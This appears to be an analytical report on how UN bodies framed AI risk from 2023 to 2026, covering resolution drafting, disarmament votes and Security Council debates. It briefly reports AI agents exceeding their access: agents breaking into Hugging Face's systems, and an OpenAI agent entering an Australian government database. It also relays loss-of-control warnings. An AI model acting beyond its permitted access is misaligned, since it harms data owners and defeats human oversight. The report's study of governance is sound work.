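| Main harms named | Discrimination, damage to information, loss of privacy, wider divides, accidents, malicious use | Wider AI divide, biased algorithms | Digital divides, online harms, AI risks not yet fully known | Digital divides and capacity gaps |
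| Main remedy | National rules, safeguards and aid | Capacity-building | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | Terms for the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Human security | By content, in parts | By content, briefly | By content, in parts | No use |
| Existential risk | No use | No use | No use | No use |
| "Human security" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| "Existential" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
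| "Human rights" | 14 | 5 | – | 1 |
| "Development" | 48 | 25 | – | 5 |
| of which "sustainable development" | 29 | 11 | – | 2 |

The counts for "development" overstate the interest in poor countries, because the word often refers to building AI systems or writing rules. But "sustainable development" alone appears more often than "human rights" in each of the three resolutions. Half of the 14 mentions of human rights in the US-led text are in names and titles, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Resolution 79/325 mentions human rights only once, but as one of the Dialogue's seven topics, so that mention arguably has more practical effect than several of the 14.

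UN members can agree on development language because they all adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 and most of them are developing countries that stand to gain from it. Human security appears where a sponsor lists specific harms, so it takes up less of the text when the list is shorter.

### One phrase for different fears

Negotiations on an Assembly resolution usually start with a draft from a sponsor or from two diplomats acting for the whole membership. Governments propose edits, and the drafters look for wording that everyone can accept. In a letter to governments, published by the United Nations (2025), the diplomats leading the 2025 talks said their latest draft combined members' edits with "bridging proposals" for areas of disagreement. If one government insists on a word and another rejects it, the drafters will probably remove it or replace it with something broader.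 Drafters also like to reuse phrases from earlier resolutions, since governments find it awkward to oppose wording they have already accepted.

The most successful of these phrases, "safe, secure and trustworthy", appears in all three resolutions on AI. In resolution 78/265, states defined such systems by qualities including "human-centric", "reliable", "explainable" and "ethical", but set no test for any of them. Governments can read the phrase in light of their own fears without accepting that another's are more important. One worried about loss of control can take "safe" to mean that people can stop the system, another that a chatbot will not encourage a child to self-harm, and a third may care mainly about "secure" because it fears hackers.

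The definition leans toward the human security framing. Most of its terms concern how AI treats people, and none requires that operators be able to shut a system down, although "reliable" comes closest. By August 2025 the drafters were using the phrase it defines without defining it, which made the phrase more open to either framing and less useful as a standard.

The US-led and China-led resolutions both call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", but the two governments apparently disagree about what that rules out. When the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, Fu cited a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI as an example of what such an environment should not include. The US government had endorsed the phrase twice and evidently did not think the proposed rule violated it.

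Sponsors may never have proposed the terms "human security" or "existential risk", so their absence from the resolutions does not prove that any government removed them from a draft. The three public drafts of resolution 79/325, from June and July 2025, contain neither term, so governments did not drop them in the last weeks of those talks.

### How the drafts of resolution 79/325 changed

Costa Rica and Spain issued their first draft of the resolution on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the part that the ICC (2025), a business organisation, reproduced in its comments, the Panel was to assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and to identify gaps in capacity-building and "model biases".

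The Panel's final mandate omits both "capabilities" and "model biases." Assessing capabilities matters most to people worried about frontier AI, while bias is a typical human security concern, so each framing lost a useful term. The omissions seem to have had little effect, because the Panel's July 2026 report covered both subjects.

Another change made the Panel less likely to tell governments what to do. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June draft introduced the requirement that reports be "non-prescriptive". The drafters also changed what governments were to negotiate afterwards and extended the exclusion of military AI.

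| Version | What the non-military wording covers | Planned follow-up on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | The Compact's commitments | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution itself | A separate resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | Same as the fourth revision | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

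The follow-up briefly became more ambitious and then weaker. A resolution or declaration could have included commitments to mutual restraint, the remedy people worried about existential risk tend to prefer. "Common understandings" may still lead to commitments, but governments have promised only to use them as input to the review of the Compact, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

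### The non-military limit

States first excluded military AI in the March 2024 resolution, by defining "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as systems in the non-military domain. In July, they wrote that the China-led resolution did "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Each exclusion applied only to the resolution that contained it.

In 2025 the limit began to apply to institutions. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) merely described the Compact as setting out actions in the non-military domain. The third revision's "does not touch" wording came almost exactly from the China-led resolution. The fourth revision made the decisive change by extending the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

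The drafts do not identify the governments that wanted this. It was easy to request because every government had already accepted similar wording. The Assembly also has a separate committee for disarmament, where the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI in November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Military powers plausibly did not want an independent panel studying their weapons, though the public drafts cannot confirm this.

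The nine civil society groups objected early, arguing in their statement on the March 2024 resolution that safeguards should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI. They also pointed out that no standard exists for separating the two when a system has both uses. Global Partners Digital (2025) repeated the point about dual-use systems in June 2025, before the limit became stricter.

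Dual use creates a practical problem for the Panel. Because a company, OpenAI, was training and testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Panel could study them. If an army had been testing the same agents, the incident would apparently have fallen outside the Panel's mandate, even if the technical causes and the danger to the public were identical.

The exclusion of military AI weakens both framings. Civilians in a war zone have an obvious claim to human security, and the experts whom the Advisory Body polled in 2024 ranked AI in armed conflict second among 14 harms. Military competition is also one of the likelier reasons for a government to deploy a system it cannot reliably control. This explicit exclusion constrained the Panel far more than the absence of the term "loss of control" from its mandate. The Panel can still write about loss of control, but it left military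 AI out of its July report because the resolution required it to.

### The vote on Russia's draft in November 2026

The Assembly's Second Committee, in which all members discuss economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance in late November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade" reported a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, on 25 November. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42 abstentions. This report appeared online while it was still 24 November in New York, so the committee probably voted that day. By either tally, fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the draft, which passed because abstentions do not count.

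РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to EconoTimes, the draft would also endorse the UN as a forum where governments discuss how civilian AI can serve development. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua joined Russia in sponsoring the text.

Russia's 13-paragraph draft includes a demand that human rights be protected at every stage of an AI system's life. The wording, as quoted by Kommersant, is nearly identical to a sentence in the US-led resolution of March 2024, which shows that Russia built part of its draft from language Western governments had already accepted. The demand would count as human security only where it is tied to a particular threat.

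| Speaker | Argument | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The draft does not create duplicate processes | Procedure |
| Cuba | Developing countries need a real role in creating AI and setting its rules | Development |
| United States | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches | Content |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the draft lacked consensus | Procedure |
| Ireland, for the European Union | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process too early | Procedure |
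| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Objections are mainly procedural | Procedure |
| Mexico | Voted in favour, but governments should respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue | Procedure |
| Zambia | Abstained because developing countries lack secured resources to take part in the second Dialogue | Money and participation |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Outside the formal explanations, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the draft as a choice against domination by a few countries and corporations. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), a Russian state media report, adds that the sponsors wanted wider access to AI for developing countries. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

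Zambia's explanation for its abstention deserves attention. Zambia was an early sponsor of the March 2024 resolution and had helped lead the talks on the Compact, so it was hardly hostile to UN work on AI. Its complaint follows from resolution 79/325, in which governments told the Secretary-General to support the new bodies from existing resources and left delegates' travel costs to voluntary funding. A country that can't pay for travel and specialist staff gains little from an affirmation that it should take part.

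### Framing, procedure or geopolitics

The reported explanations barely support the idea that governments split over framing. Nobody argued that the draft neglected human extinction or people whom AI is already harming. Cuba and Russia raised unequal access, but the Western governments that voted no had supported stronger language on access in the China-led resolution. The US did object to the draft's content, but its objection concerned neutrality between technologies, not the seriousness of any danger.

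Procedure explains more of the objection. Ireland probably had the review of the Compact in mind when it spoke of a separate process. Under Resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which does not take place until May 2027, are to consult governments before that review. It is fair to object that a Russian resolution adopted in late 2026 could establish agreed language before those consultations had properly begun, even if every sentence in the draft was harmless.

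But procedural objections do not usually attract 57 votes. The number of governments that joined the United States stands out, since only three countries voted against the text on international trade and three against one on sand and dust storms. The recorded vote itself was not unusual, because the committee voted on 12 of its 13 texts at the same meeting. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports votes on nine of 12 other drafts on 24 November, with the United States opposing several.

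When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February, US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, as Newsday reported. Nine months later, many of the same allies opposed a Russian text supporting the Panel. They had not turned against the Panel, so they were most likely objecting to both Russia's sponsorship and the way it had brought the text forward. The war in Ukraine gives many of these governments a reason to deny Russia a diplomatic success, though none of the reported explanations mentions the war.

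The United States is a separate case because its position had changed, and it would probably have opposed the November draft whoever had sponsored it. In 2024 it sponsored a resolution that reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. A United Nations press account shows that in 2025 it dissociated itself from an unrelated resolution partly because that text reaffirmed the same plan. After the Panel vote in February 2026, The Republic quoted the US representative as refusing to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

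Most of the other opponents seem to have had a procedural objection that geopolitics made much harder to resolve. A better test would be a vote on a similar text, proposed after proper consultations by a sponsor that both sides trust, such as Costa Rica. If that also drew 57 votes against, the disagreement would have to be about the content.

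## Military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament work

Governments discuss weapons and civilian AI in separate UN meetings, usually through different diplomats. Each year the General Assembly divides its agenda among six main committees, all open to every member state. The First Committee covers disarmament and international security, so it handles autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear forces and military AI in general.

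Much of the detailed work on autonomous weapons happens outside the Assembly, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and five protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, partly because the CCW already regulated weapons according to their effects on people and partly because the main military powers belong to it. The parties decide by consensus. The Assembly can urge them to act but can't instruct them.

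This separation helps delegates who argue from human security, because they can appeal to existing duties. The laws of war already require every army to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers only armed conflict, so it does not apply to police drones or to an algorithm that deprives refugees of their livelihood.

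The existential risk framing probably loses more than the human security framing, because the Scientific Panel is not allowed to study military AI and the First Committee has no equivalent panel. Klare (2025) notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that delegates also left military uses out of the Assembly's September 2025 meeting on AI governance. However, First Committee diplomats discuss nuclear war every year and already accept that a weapon could kill millions.

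### From landmines to autonomous weapons

The campaign on autonomous weapons is part of humanitarian disarmament. Older arms control focused mainly on whether a weapon made war between states more likely, while humanitarian disarmament starts from the people a weapon injures. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes a single community of states and organisations working that autumn on autonomous weapons in Geneva and cluster munitions in Laos. Its approach is human security in substance, since it protects civilians from violence and measures success by the harm they avoid.

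The ban on anti-personnel landmines was the model for efforts to restrict military AI. In the early 1990s, surgeons and aid workers reported that these mines were maiming civilians long after wars had ended. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, alongside a coalition of charities, and 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, presented it as human security in practice.

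Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives that may lie unexploded for years. At their 2006 review conference, the CCW's parties would not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks a few months later, and they produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

Human Rights Watch and other veterans of the landmine campaign launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Like earlier coalitions, it works with smaller states and judges proposals by their effect on civilians. Before the CCW talks opened, Travers (2026) also asked, in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, what they would mean for civilian protection.

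The landmine precedent fits in one respect, because a landmine also strikes without anyone choosing the victim, and campaigners had already persuaded most governments that this was unacceptable. But a surgeon can recognise a mine injury, while investigators may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target of a drone strike. Mines were also cheap and of limited value to most armies, while autonomy is becoming more useful every year. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars.

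Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban. Their decisions suggest that a people-centred treaty can lose support when members fear invasion, even if they still accept that the weapon harms civilians.

### The resolutions on autonomous weapons

In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban those that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject that December and has taken it up every year since. Votes below are given in the order for, against and abstaining.

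| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on the views of governments and others | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The Assembly's requests became more ambitious. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that in 2023 the Assembly was only to collect opinions, including those of the Red Cross, scientists and industry. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* points out that the New York talks mattered because they brought in countries outside the CCW. In 2025, for the first time in these resolutions, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards a text that could serve as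 a basis for negotiations.

Votes in favour rose from 152 to 166 largely because more countries took part in 2024. The share in favour stayed between 90% and 93% in all three years. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase between the committee and Assembly votes in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that added their votes in the Assembly. In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

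The opposition changed more, although Russia and Belarus voted against every time in the Assembly. The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one, together with Israel, North Korea and Burundi. India opposed the first resolution but by 2025 neither opposed nor abstained.

The 2025 resolution describes harms in less people-centred terms than the campaign behind it does. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes a passage that lists humanitarian crises alongside arms races, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups. Most of these are concerns about state security, so the resolution only partly uses the human security framing, and governments with little interest in that framing had other reasons to vote yes.

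Opponents of the 2025 text accepted much of its wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* shows that members voted separately on 11 paragraphs and that nobody voted against five of them. Members disagreed mostly about where the talks should lead.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group had to finish its work before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the group's members agreed a text defining autonomous weapons in September, a first step towards treaty talks. The next step was a mandate to negotiate.

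Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

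The conference weakened the mandate step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty, gives this sequence:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
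- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase Guterres had used. The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. So by December 2026, the Secretary-General's deadline, there was no treaty and no agreement to negotiate one.

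The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The president's view has some merit, because the experts now have to produce a text instead of only exchanging views. But both the final draft and any decision to make it law will need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it at either stage.

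At the conference, Russia contended that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. The humanitarian argument has a weakness in a consensus forum, since a government can endorse the aim of preventing civilian deaths and still deny that a new rule is necessary.

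Løvold quotes two critics of the result from different traditions. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts "civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, complained of an "empty agreement". At least on this subject, people who worry about catastrophe want much the same rule as those who worry about civilians.

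Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can now negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, or ask the Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. They would get a stronger text, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also grew out of humanitarian disarmament, had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do better if it restrained the many countries that buy drones, even if the few that design the best ones did not join.

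### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communication links and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. AI could help sort radar and satellite data faster than people can. But a system trained on bad data, or fed false data by an enemy, could report an attack that is not happening. A president with minutes to decide may have no time to check the warning and may trust the machine, which could lead to nuclear war even if no AI system fires a weapon.

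fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the leading sponsors of a resolution on the subject. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that it expresses concern about technical faults leading to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. This is catastrophic risk by content.

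On 1 December 2025 the Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes every nuclear-armed state except China, India and Pakistan.

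The Western opponents had already accepted the main principle. France, the United Kingdom and the United States declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The opponents more likely objected to who was making the demand and how far it reached. A government that promises human control over launch decisions can still automate early warning, but the Assembly's wording covers the whole command system, the details of which governments keep closely secret.

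Klare connects the American vote to a wider resistance to international rules on AI, which is plausible for the United States but does not explain the British and French votes. Britain and France did not oppose either of the year's other resolutions on military AI. They joined the United States in asking for votes on several nuclear disarmament texts unrelated to AI, so the resolution's nuclear subject probably mattered more to them than AI did.

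### The resolution on AI in the military domain

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. The sponsors wanted richer countries to voluntarily share knowledge with developing ones, and they asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on areas other than autonomous weapons.

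The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI is closer to development and general caution than to human security or existential risk. It mentions gaps between countries, and its 2025 successor refers to "opportunities and challenges" from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives, a list broad enough to cover almost any government's concerns.

The Assembly adopted the 2025 version by 167 votes to 5 and decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, voted against this one, saying that the process risked leading to centralised global control over a critical technology. The sponsors had asked for little more than another round of talks. The US position changed with the new administration, which took office in January 2025 and wanted American dominance in AI.

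### Which argument won more votes

On the 2025 figures, the more people-centred text did much better than the catastrophe-centred one.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for, against, abstaining | 164–6–7 | 118–9–44 |
| Share in favour | 93% | 69% |
| Nuclear-armed states against | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | The same four, France and the United Kingdom |
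| Demand | Continue work towards negotiations | Keep human control now |
| Follow-up by December 2026 | Two years of drafting, legal form undecided | No treaty talks |

Neither argument persuaded the states that matter most. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against all three military AI resolutions in 2025, regardless of the reasons offered. China and Türkiye, a major drone maker, abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. The humanitarian argument did not drive away Britain and France, but both could support further talks without giving up much.

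The 46-vote gap is weak evidence about framing because the two texts also differed in subject and strength of demand. Other disarmament votes from the same session, all recorded by Reaching Critical Will, help separate these influences.

| 2025 resolution | Main concern | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Civilian harm | 159–1–19 |
| Cluster munitions ban | Civilian harm | 138–2–35 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | Civilian harm on a catastrophic scale | 135–11–33 |
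| Reducing nuclear danger | Nuclear catastrophe | 117–50–11 |
| Keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | Catastrophic attack | Adopted without a vote |

The resolution on human control of nuclear command received 118 votes, almost exactly as many as "Reducing nuclear danger", which had no special focus on AI. This suggests that the result reflected a standing bloc of governments that support nuclear restraint more than the persuasiveness of arguments about catastrophe. The humanitarian resolution on nuclear weapons received 17 more votes than the one on nuclear command, which may reflect a small advantage for focusing on people. But the humanitarian campaign had been running for more than a decade, while the resolution on nuclear command was new.

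The same governments also tend to use both arguments. Austria and Mexico sponsored the nuclear command text and belonged to the group of seven that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear tests caused humanitarian harm to local people, backed a resolution about a future disaster. The United States changed its vote on military AI while the sponsors' case stayed much the same, so a country's vote can depend more on its government than on what the sponsors write.

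These two cases differ in too many ways to establish which framing is generally more persuasive. The answer may depend heavily on whom a resolution restrains. Every nuclear-armed state let the terrorism resolution pass without a vote, even though it concerns some of the worst weapons in existence, presumably because the terrorists it restrains are not represented in the Assembly.

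## The Security Council's AI meetings from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly excluded military AI from the work of the newer UN bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Security Council members can discuss both civilian and military AI at the same meeting, but they have to connect the subject to international peace and security, which is much easier for some AI harms than for others.

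### The link to peace and security

AI is not a separate item on the Council's agenda. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the official record of one AI meeting, places the subject under the broad agenda item that gives the record its title. South Korea used the same item a year later, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and AI usually comes up when the country holding it chooses AI for its "signature event". That government also picks the theme and proposes the outside speakers, so each meeting partly reflects what it wanted to discuss.

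Weapons, cyberattacks on a foreign power grid and false missile warnings all have an obvious link to peace and security, but a welfare algorithm that wrongly stops benefits to thousands of families does not. The government responsible can also argue that the Charter bars the UN from intervening in its domestic affairs.

Speakers in the Council who care about slower harms tend to present them as causes of conflict. In September 2025 Guterres told the Council that AI's demand for energy, water and minerals was creating new tensions. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that Russia's representative cited an estimate that AI could take over nearly 40% of jobs, and said that a wider digital divide might lead to new conflicts. Losing a job to AI is a human security problem whether or not a war follows, but speakers in the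 Council justify raising it by pointing to the possibility of war.

Council members can interpret "a threat to international peace and security" broadly when they want to. In 2014 they applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in Africa, although it was not a military threat. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and conflict, objecting to an automatic link between the two. Ebola was an emergency visibly crossing borders, while the climate resolution concerned a general source of danger. If the Council treats AI in the same way, it will respond more readily to a disaster under way than to a small chance of a much larger one. That would disadvantage the existential risk framing, which depends on acting early.

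Loss of control is an awkward case for the Council because there may be no hostile government to blame. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. It adds that members have barely worked out how AI bears on Article 39 of the Charter, under which they decide whether a threat to the peace exists.

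In 2026, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, the Center on International Cooperation reports. This is a good argument about misuse, but it does not cover a system that escapes its operators with no attacker involved. Australia's prime minister gave an example closer to that case on the day of the French meeting, when he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. If a foreign intelligence service had done this, Australia would have had a dispute with another state, and an agent acting without orders could cause a similar one.

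### Four meetings compared

Guterres briefed the Council at the first three meetings, alongside the outside experts listed here.

| | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | United Kingdom | United States | South Korea | France |
| Stated theme | Opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security | Artificial intelligence | AI and international peace and security | AI and international security |
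| Outside briefers | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yann LeCun (Meta and New York University), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
| Main harms raised | Repression, military use, misuse, extinction | Cyberattacks, surveillance, autonomous weapons, inequality | Military use, disinformation, unequal access, loss of control | Loss of control, biological and cyber misuse, concentrated power |
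| Council decision | None | None | None | None reported |

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Unlike China, which was worried about governments losing control of AI, the United States was worried about governments using it against their own citizens. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

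Human extinction also came up at that first meeting. Zeng told members that AI carried a risk of it and suggested that they consider a working group on AI, which the Council did not create. Guterres, in a broad survey of AI, passed on developers' warnings of catastrophic and existential risks.

The American meeting of 19 December 2024 was more optimistic. Secretary of State Antony Blinken talked about new medicines, better disaster forecasts and battery materials before turning to cyberattacks and the surveillance of journalists (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). Britain titled its statement *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, raised unequal access, saying that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that a few countries should not decide how to govern it (Zhang 2024, *China’s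 envoy*).

Between 2024 and 2026 the discussion shifted towards loss of control of AI, partly because of new evidence and probably also because of who briefed the Council. The United States invited LeCun, and South Korea and France invited Bengio. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for the same line of research, but LeCun, unlike Bengio, has long dismissed warnings of extinction.

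### Both framings in the 2025 debate

South Korea's meeting on 24 September 2025 was an open debate, so countries outside the Council could also ask to speak, and Poland, Fiji, Kyrgyzstan and others did.

Bengio gave the clearest statement of the existential risk framing at any of the four meetings, though he did not use the term. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", putting all of humanity at risk. He wanted governments to plan for such risks "even if their probability is small", and he called for international red lines and technology to verify that countries respect them. His remarks match the framing on whose safety is at stake, what the harm is, how probable it is and how to address it. On timing, he said some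 AI systems might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years.

Bengio also described present harms as early signs of the same problem. He explained that nobody knows how to align the most advanced AI reliably, and then mentioned chatbots that had endangered people in a mental health crisis. The Scientific Panel made a similar connection the following year.

Choi, the other outside briefer, spoke mainly about access to AI. She said that a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that these models work poorly in many languages. She asked governments to fund smaller systems that need less data and computing power, and to fund shared infrastructure for countries that cannot afford their own.

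African governments were more forceful on unequal access. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that internet coverage was 38% in Africa and over 68% worldwide. He added that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. These figures are about development, but his argument moved towards human security when he named a threat to people, saying that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing such technologies.

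Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said Africans had suffered after every critical invention, citing the technology used to enslave them and the gunpowder that killed them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He wanted a global AI framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Bengio had listed concentrated power among his three main risks at the same meeting. Both wanted limits on the same companies and governments, though Kabba argued from centuries of harm to Africans and Bengio from forecasts about future machines.

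Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, came closest to the language of the Assembly's 2012 resolution on human security. He spoke of human dignity and risks to "the livelihoods of societies", and he asked the Council to support guidelines on biased algorithms, privacy and vulnerable groups in peacekeeping and security operations. Tying the guidelines to operations the Council oversees was a sensible way to get around the peace and security requirement.

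The US representative rejected both framings, calling "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called 'existential risks'" dangers to progress. The United States also opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

### The briefers of September 2026

France made frontier AI risk the subject of the meeting on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council had never before devoted a meeting to the dangers of AI systems as they grow more capable, such as loss of control. The Scientific Panel had published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier.

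Bengio, now co-chair of the Panel, named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing frontier AI.

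He most sharply criticized the companies whose chief executives were briefing alongside him, saying that they admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes his reply to their argument that competition forces them to hurry: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

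Each company could slow down by itself, but it might lose customers and researchers to a rival that did not, and the danger to the public might then fall very little. Bengio is right that slowing down is a choice, but the companies' argument about rivals is also a good reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

Altman told members that "we could lose control of the future to AI". This counts as existential risk by content, because losing control of the future implies a permanent loss. He said companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also wanted common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share warnings. His condition for building a system would be demanding if outsiders rather than the companies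 judged the evidence.

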